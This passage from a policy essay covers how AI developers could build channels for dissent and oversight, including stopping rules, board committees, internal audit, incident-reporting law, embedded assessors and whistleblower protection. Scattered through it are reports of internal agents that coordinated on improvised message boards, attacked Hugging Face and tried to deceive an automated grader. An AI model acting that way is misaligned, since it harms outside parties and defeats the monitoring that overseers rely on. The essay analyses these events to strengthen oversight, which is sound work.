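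In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models and said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Associated Press, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). No outsider could check whether OpenAI had met this condition. A careful developer can also rewrite its rules, as Anthropic did when it revised its promise to pause.

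A company could make its stopping rule harder to rewrite by publishing changes months before they take effect, keeping the old rule for any model already in training, or requiring the consent of people who do not answer to the chief executive. Each of these measures would block a convenient change made just as a model approached a limit. They would also slow changes that tighten the rule, so a sensible version would apply only to changes that loosen it.

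### NASA's technical authority

Before the loss of Columbia, the Shuttle programme's managers controlled its budget, schedule and technical requirements, so somebody who would suffer from a delay could waive the requirement that caused it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It alone would grant waivers and decide what counted as an anomaly. Under this arrangement, Lawrence Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint six times, and the Shuttle's managers could not have chosen a milder label for the foam loss of October 2002.

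NASA created the authority in 2005 and reorganized it the following year into separate lines for engineering, safety and crew health. NASA also added a formal dissent procedure to its rules. Anyone who objects to a decision can have the objection written down and sent up the hierarchy, if necessary as far as the head of the agency.

A disagreement soon tested the arrangement. In June 2006, at the review before the Shuttle Discovery's next flight, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recorded a "no-go" because foam might still break off one part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the Shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and landed safely.

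Given the research on near misses, we should not treat the safe landing as proof that Griffin was right. But the way objections reached decision-makers had improved since Challenger. The officials with the final say over that launch never heard of the engineers' doubts, while in 2006 Griffin had two signed objections in front of him and had to explain his decision publicly. NASA's technical authority could make a concern impossible to overlook, but the person at the top could still accept the risk.

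Some reviewers doubted that NASA had changed enough. Seven members of the task group that checked its preparations for flying again added a separate statement to the group's 2005 report, criticizing the agency's leadership and the influence that launch dates still had. Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT simulated how the new authority might develop. In about three-quarters of the runs it stayed effective for a long time, and in the rest it gained influence quickly and then collapsed. Even in the good runs, risk gradually rose again as people began to treat safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, but the NRC's office for studying failures and the safety group at Davis-Besse had ended in much the same way.

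### Board-level bodies at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the board (OpenAI, 2024). The chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member, so he had a part in overseeing his own decisions. He left the committee later that year. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, it has been a committee of the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company.

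Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told reporters that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but would not say whether it ever had, according to Fortune (2025). Kolter later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

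Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works less directly. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, trustees with no financial stake in the company elect a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority.

| | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Can require safeguards and halt a release | Elects directors; must approve risk assessments that lean heavily on what competitors are doing |
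| Information | The chair may attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information that the board gets | Notice of certain major corporate decisions, and the assessments it has to approve |
| Known use | Two formal requests for delay, and further delays caused by its questions | Has elected directors; no publicly known case of delaying a model |
| Main weakness | Part-time members and no known staff of its own | A large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers, under the 2023 terms |

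OpenAI's committee has more formal power, because it can act on a particular model. Its record is better than critics might have expected, but two uncontested requests are weak evidence of what would happen if it tried to stop a release that executives badly wanted. OpenAI has not said which models were involved or why.

The committee's bigger problem is probably a lack of information. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it had heard about the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face. Its power to halt a release may not have covered an internal test anyway. If the committee learns only what the company's board learns, it will miss any warning that doesn't reach the board, and in June 2026 the warnings seem to have stopped several levels below the board. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had anyone working for it full time.

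The committee may also depend on staff it does not control. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the company can reorganize the people who supply the committee's evidence, the committee is less independent than its formal powers suggest.

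OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company was worried about unauthorized behaviour. The Associated Press attributed the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers. The committee may also have been involved, but this looks more like managers acting on staff concerns.

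### Auditors who report to the board

Schuett's proposal for internal audit would give a board its own source of information. An internal audit team checks whether a company's risk management works, and reports to the directors instead of the executives. Auditors could sit in on safety meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a framework's rules were being followed. They could also take reports from employees who were afraid to go to their managers. Because the auditors work for the company, an employee could tell them about a dangerous model without sending secrets outside it.

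The evidence from other industries is encouraging but indirect. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Nobody has tested the effect of internal audit at an AI developer, since none appeared to have an internal audit team when Schuett wrote.

The proposal lists its own weaknesses. Executives often find informal ways to influence supposedly independent auditors, audits slow people down, and few candidates understand both auditing and AI. Audits can also be superficial, as the one at Davis-Besse was.

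Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare auditing models with auditing the decision process. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it is expensive and the findings go out of date quickly. Major models were appearing about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss most of them. Auditing the decision process is cheaper, and the findings stay current longer because the process changes less often.

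An audit of that second kind could have helped OpenAI early in 2026. Even an auditor who knew nothing about hacking could have asked who was allowed to stop a test at night, who approved restarting it and where a researcher should report agents that were talking to one another. The company promised to clarify these points only after the attack.

### Training captains as well as crews

Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, suggest countering rigid responses to emergencies with crew resource management, a kind of training for airline crews, and with the habits of high-reliability organizations, which do dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents. They draw on earlier research from several fields, and the evidence is much stronger for the airline training than for the habits.

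In December 1978, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while the captain dealt with a landing gear problem. The other crew members knew that fuel was running low and mentioned it, but not forcefully enough to get his attention. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. In 1981, United introduced crew resource management, which teaches captains to ask for information and junior crew to state a concern, propose an action and repeat themselves if nobody responds, though the captain still makes the decision. Training both ranks together also addresses the hostility that, according to Driskell and Salas, arose when only the juniors learned to be assertive.

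In a 2008 meta-analysis, Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations of the training and found that it had large effects on crews' attitudes and behaviour and a smaller effect on their knowledge. They could not tell whether it prevented accidents, because aviation accidents are so rare that a trial would have to be impractically large.

Hospitals have also adopted the training, and its effect on deaths is easier to measure there because deaths are more common. Julia Neily and colleagues reported in 2010 that deaths after surgery fell by 18% at 74 American veterans' hospitals that had adopted the training, compared with 7% at 34 that had not yet adopted it. The hospitals were not chosen at random. Peter Nielsen and colleagues published a randomized trial in 2007 that covered more than 28,000 births at 15 hospitals and found no significant effect on harm to mothers and babies.

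The veterans' hospitals had also introduced briefings and checklists in the operating theatre, and coaches followed up for a year. These measures may explain the better result, although the two kinds of care differ enough that it is hard to be sure. If they do, an AI developer should expect little from a one-day course on speaking up. It might gain more from a short meeting before each risky test, in which the most junior person says what would make them want to stop.

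Research on high-reliability organizations began with close observation of places such as US Navy aircraft carriers. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts described in 1987 how authority on a carrier could shift to whoever knew most about a problem, regardless of rank. Very junior sailors could halt landings if they saw a danger. In a story often repeated in this literature, a seaman on the Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the flight deck. Commanders diverted airborne planes to bases on land while the crew searched the deck, and the next day they praised the seaman at a ceremony.

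Formally thanking people who call a halt matters as much as giving them the authority to do so. In the worked example, about 98% of justified halts turn up nothing, so a company that thanks people only when they find a real intrusion will soon have few people willing to call a halt.

The researchers picked organizations for their good records, which weakens their findings because failed organizations may have had similar habits. Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), examined the American nuclear weapons command, which also had an excellent reputation, and found a series of close calls and people with good reasons to play them down. Carrier crews also repeat the same operation thousands of times, so they know who the expert is. At OpenAI, by contrast, two teams each had part of the evidence before the attack, and neither could have been called the best informed.

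### Appointed critics and real ones

A company with too little dissent can appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the plan. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone.

A person who really disagrees seems to be more useful than someone assigned to play devil's advocate. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared a genuine dissenter with several kinds of assigned ones, and the genuine dissenter prompted more original thinking. In a related experiment, the devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. Perhaps people stop worrying about an objection once they know somebody was told to make it.

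Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenters are wrong. In a 2006 study, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a hiring decision and divided the relevant facts among the members. Groups whose members began with different favourites found the best candidate more often than groups that agreed, even when nobody had favoured that candidate at first, because the disagreement kept people exchanging facts. Nobody risked a career in these short experiments, so they provide less evidence about how to encourage dissent than about its value.

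One way for a company to get sincere dissent is to give authority to people who already disagree with it. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. That month, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level.

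That is very far from a devil's advocate. Christiano also became only the second member of the foundation's board without a vote on the company's board, where he is an observer. But he is joining an existing committee, and one persuasive member cannot make up for reports the committee never receives.

### Central command with open reporting

An executive might object that none of these measures suits an emergency. If agents are attacking a hospital, people need orders, and letting many employees read the details increases the risk of a leak.

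Crew resource management shows that orders and open reporting are compatible. Katherine Klein and colleagues found something similar in a 2006 study of trauma teams at an American hospital. Senior doctors handed control to junior ones during routine treatment, took it back when a patient got worse, and handed it over again once they no longer needed it. The study relied on observation and interviews and did not measure whether more patients survived.

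A developer could let one on-call person stop a run alone but require two senior people from different departments to restart it. While the run was stopped, any employee could add an observation to the incident record, even without the authority to stop or restart runs. Such a record would have given the researchers who knew about improvised message boards an obvious place to mention them before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

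The security objection is stronger, especially for a model's weights or a working method of attack, but people rarely need either to challenge a decision. Gomez and colleagues distinguish technical information from policies, incident records and interviews, and suggest that auditors could examine the most sensitive material in a sealed environment or for a limited time. Similarly, a company could hide the attack code from most of its staff but let them see that a monitor raised an alert, who responded and what that person decided.

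Somebody also has to be responsible for reading the record, or it will do no more good than the NRC's logbook on Davis-Besse.

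## Measures from outside the company: reporting, assessors, whistleblower law and shared limits

When a company keeps its incident records to itself, other companies cannot learn from them. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood when they could descend towards Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United learned of the mistake through its confidential reporting scheme and warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

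### How pilots report their own mistakes

The FAA launched a national reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it reports. NASA's analysts may phone the sender for details. They then remove the names and return the slip that identifies the sender, so NASA no longer knows who wrote the report.

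In return, the FAA offers limited immunity. It may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or signs of incompetence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

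The system has received more than two million reports. They are good at revealing that a problem exists and how it looked to the people involved, but they can't show how common it is. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports may mean more mistakes or only more willingness to admit them. NASA also does not check most of the accounts.

Even a good report may not lead to action. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, a 737 MAX captain reported through the system that the aircraft's flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". The Dallas Morning News drew attention to this report in March 2019, after the second crash.

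A similar system for AI might have helped in May 2026, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents using improvised message boards. If a staff member had reported this to a neutral body, Anthropic might have checked its own tests two months earlier. But anonymity would be harder to protect than it is in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have written a given report, but perhaps a dozen people work on a particular training run, and the technical details alone might identify who wrote the report.

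### What the law makes developers report

AI developers' legal duties fall on companies rather than individuals and apply mostly to harm that has already happened. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

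| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must developers report? | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Largely the same incidents | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights |
| To whom? | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
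| How fast? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Are internal-only models covered? | Yes | Yes, on California's pattern | Disputed |
| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

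California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This improves on rules about product launches.

But the attack on Hugging Face may not have been reportable in California. It injured nobody, and the law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found that the agents meant to deceive an automated grader rather than people, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the attack did or did not qualify. The message board that staff saw in May would almost certainly not have been reportable.

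Europe's voluntary code covers the attack more clearly, because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, and Meta has refused. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts the summer's tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission may soon test the argument. Reuters reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

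In all three places, developers mostly decide for themselves whether to report near misses. Aviation came to collect reports of near misses as well as crashes. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, it had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios that the lack of one was "the big issue". The company began publishing cases within two weeks, but it is free to stop.

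### Assessors inside OpenAI

Assessors who work inside a company might find problems that the company has missed and so could not report to a regulator. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named the first four organizations.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, would send six people for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they would examine: whether training rewards models for undermining controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and decide what to prioritise there.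 Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, would spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, would help monitor and debug training.

The assessors get more access than outsiders usually do, including to some unreleased models, training records and raw chains of thought. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff can request more during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

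Assessors have even less access to people. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for such work existed yet.

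This restriction matters a lot for the problem OpenAI had in June. The researchers who knew about message boards might have mentioned them to a visitor over lunch, but they probably wouldn't have asked to join an approved list first. Messages between staff would also be the best evidence of whether managers felt threatened, which outsiders haven't been able to establish.

### Who controls the findings

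The publication terms are better than those for some earlier work. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. Under the new arrangement, Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, and OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information. The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) bar OpenAI from asking Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Both groups can tell readers when a redaction has affected their conclusions.

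Two other terms are more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can examine at least one internal-only model but cannot publish any results about it. An internal-only model did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and if Transluce found similar behaviour in another one, it could be unable to tell the public.

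The Safety and Security Committee, though, will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. This partly fixes the committee's main weakness, which is that it relies on what managers report to it.

Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. If that fails, it can go directly to the committee. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, as *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, points out. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are on the committee, which makes it more independent than the board as a whole, but the process still ends inside OpenAI. No assessor can appeal to a regulator to get access.

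The conflict-of-interest rules cover the obvious problems. OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which usually delay staff moves between an assessor and the company it assesses. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI supplies the computing power and must approve Transluce's staff. Goodfire's position is more awkward because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined.

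*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's wider principles for assessors, which include time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. This is normal practice for security flaws, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how managers make decisions, since criminals can't exploit such a finding.

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed over the arrangement. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access and was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision still under discussion. Nightingale thought the access was too limited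 to test the claims Apollo was supposed to assess, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported the same concern.

The talks may still produce wider access. But Apollo's claims concern training, testing and internal use, and nobody can check all of these by looking at part of one model's training. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such assessments "may not amount to much" without enough access, resources and influence on decisions.

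The assessors can criticize OpenAI publicly, as Meinke did, which has some value. But they cannot choose what to examine, and a company that sets those limits can keep an honest assessor from seeing the worst evidence without altering the report. INPO's inspectors routinely interviewed nuclear plant staff, and a company that resisted them had to deal with the NRC, whereas OpenAI's assessors have no such regulator to support them.

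### The exit agreements of 2024

If assessors cannot speak freely to employees, employees need a safe way to approach outsiders. For years, OpenAI made this risky. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees were asked to sign agreements that forbade them to criticize the company for life or even to mention the agreement. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity had made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

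Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce the terms. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that other OpenAI agreements had discouraged staff from speaking to federal regulators.

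The agreements restricted information, but they are weak evidence for threat rigidity. OpenAI was already using them as part of its ordinary paperwork before the scandal, and it became more open once the scandal threatened its reputation.

### Warning about a danger that breaks no law

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. For example, an engineer who thinks a model is evading its tests may be right about the danger but unable to name a law that anyone has broken.

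SB 53 closes part of this gap. It forbids developers from punishing an employee who reports a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update the person who made the report every month, and report to directors every quarter.

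Only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents get this protection. Contractors do not qualify, and a product engineer who happens to find a problem may not either. The law does not protect employees who go to a reporter. The threshold for catastrophic risk is also high. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring had lost their jobs, they might have struggled to show reasonable cause to fear 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

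Other laws cover more people. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. New York's labour law also protects former employees and individual contractors, and it covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger isn't catastrophic. It would be a good template for AI whistleblower laws, though many of the people who train frontier models work in California. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats the purpose of the Act's rules without violating their wording.

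The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would go furthest. It would protect employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company broke no law, and they could not sign away this protection in an exit agreement. Neither house of Congress appears to have passed the bill by early December 2026. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

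Legal protection for whistleblowers mostly lets them sue after losing their jobs, so an employee with valuable shares and a career in a small industry may still stay silent.

### When stopping means being overtaken

None of these measures addresses the simplest explanation for why developers carry on, which is that if one company stops, its rivals may overtake it and the world may be no safer. A well-informed, open-minded executive could reach this conclusion without narrowing their attention or falling back on habit.

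Suppose two developers must each choose whether to pause. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first developer.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| First developer pauses | 8 | 0 |
| First developer continues | 6 | 3 |

If the rival pauses with probability q, the expected value of pausing is 8q and the expected value of continuing is 6q + 3(1 − q), or 3 + 3q. Pausing is better when q exceeds 0.6. With the same payoffs, a developer will continue if it thinks its rival is 50% likely to pause, but will pause if it thinks the chance is 70%. In this case, reliable information about the rival can be enough to stop the race.

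Now suppose that getting ahead alone is worth 10 instead of 6. Continuing then has an expected value of 3 + 7q, which is higher than the 8q from pausing, however much the developer trusts its rival. Somebody therefore has to make continuing less attractive. A 4-point penalty for continuing would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a more complex mathematical model with similar results. In the model, when trust between companies is low, every stable outcome is a race that ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, companies may either race or stop at once, and with high trust, endless racing becomes very unlikely. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that companies need ways to share information and verify it. The model cannot measure how much OpenAI and Anthropic trust each other.

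Competition explains some decisions much better than others. It gives a company a strong reason to avoid a six-month pause, but almost none to refuse to spend half an hour reading agents' messages on 27 June. It also does not easily explain why OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training in 2026 without a promise from the other. If rivalry is the main cause, developers should hold back more when they have a clear lead or can see that others are doing the same, whereas a rigid company would carry on even then.

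### Shared limits and the objections to them

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *An Alien Mind* that every developer should have to slow down under the same conditions (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had "shared safety bars". He argued that companies' own frameworks should then become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies.

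Developers' policies already contain some of what a shared limit would need. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that eight of 12 companies' policies included conditions for halting development, and nine included conditions for halting a release. xAI's policy had conditions only for halting a release, and Cohere's had neither. But the companies define dangerous abilities differently, and Anthropic has since weakened its promise to pause. A shared limit needs one definition of the dangerous ability, one test for it, and someone other than the developer to judge the result.

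Pachocki also thinks the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds this circular because the proposed remedy for powerful AI is more powerful AI. The two positions are compatible if a shared limit lets developers build defences up to a certain level of risk. But any developer could call its next model defensive, so someone would have to check that claim too.

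By 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman were proposing common safety standards in OpenAI's name. The company had also published its record of how well successive models predict text, a rough measure of progress. Mowshowitz called this an excellent sign. Anthropic soon published Claude's record too, but said that OpenAI's "speed limit" would not work, according to Paktechstan, the site that carried Faisal's report. Both companies want slower development, but they disagree about what to limit.

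On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

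American antitrust law generally lets companies make the same decision independently, and lets competitors jointly ask the government for a rule. A private promise that each will stop if the others do is much riskier. That risk is a reason to put a shared limit into law, or at least to have each developer adopt its own trigger for stopping and let an independent body verify it. Antitrust risk is a poor reason to withhold a safety warning, such as telling a competitor that its test environment may be connected to the internet.

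US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has raised a different objection. According to Axios, he argued that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), an unofficial Chinese commentary on Pachocki's essay, makes almost the opposite complaint. It argues that slowing down would keep the trailing country permanently behind, and that compulsory standards and audits would write the leaders' position into law.

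Bessent's objection is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone. A treaty could overcome this objection only if each country could verify what the other was training, which is difficult when a dangerous model may never leave a company's data centres. The objection hardly applies to most of the measures in this section, because an American developer would not lose its lead to China by reporting an intrusion within 72 hours or letting an assessor speak to its staff.

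### When fear of punishment keeps people quiet

Outside pressure may cause the rigidity it is meant to prevent. Lawsuits, fines and hostile headlines threaten a company's interests. Threat-rigidity theory predicts that leaders who blame outsiders for such a threat, and expect to prevail, will share less information and keep decisions to themselves.

A company can also choose secrecy because reporting would cost more. Suppose that reporting an incident would cost it $5 million in legal fees and lost business, and that a concealed incident has a 10% chance of coming out. Concealment is then cheaper on average unless exposure would cost more than $50 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation hardly changes this. The state could raise the fine, protect whistleblowers so that concealment is more likely to fail, or keep the first report confidential so that reporting costs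 less. If confidentiality cut the cost of reporting to $500,000, reporting would be cheaper whenever exposure would cost more than $5 million.

OpenAI shows some sign of this problem. Lawyers helped run its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Its voluntary framework contains a promise to stop development, but the framework it wrote to comply with state and European law omits that promise. Companies have a reason to promise less if the law punishes them for breaking their promises, but lawmakers can avoid this by specifying the minimum promise themselves.

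Yet pressure from publicity has also made OpenAI more open, first about its exit agreements and then about its agents. How an outside body uses that pressure seems to matter more than the amount of it.

The clearest evidence comes from Denmark, which in 2001 made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers but promised confidentiality and freedom from punishment for most mistakes. It also became an offence to fail to report or to reveal who had reported. According to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, of the country's air traffic service, reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. More mistakes surely can't explain an increase that large, so fear had probably kept controllers from reporting most incidents before.

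Openness doesn't have to bring more lawsuits either. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began admitting medical errors to patients and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no comparison hospitals, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may explain only part of the drop.

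Under the Danish approach, AI developers would file a short, confidential first report of any unauthorized action by a model, including near misses. Penalties would be heavy for concealment and light for honest mistakes. The body receiving the reports would warn other developers quickly and publish an account once the flaw was fixed. Immunity should protect the engineer who reports and perhaps spare the company a regulatory fine, but it should not cover deliberate recklessness or compensation for people the model harmed.

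The investigators should also be separate from the people who impose penalties. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air crashes but cannot fine anyone, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Victims can still sue and collect their own evidence. If an AI investigator had the same status, on-call staff could explain why they let a test continue without every answer being treated as an admission of guilt. The investigator would also need the legal power to demand the messages staff exchanged at the time.
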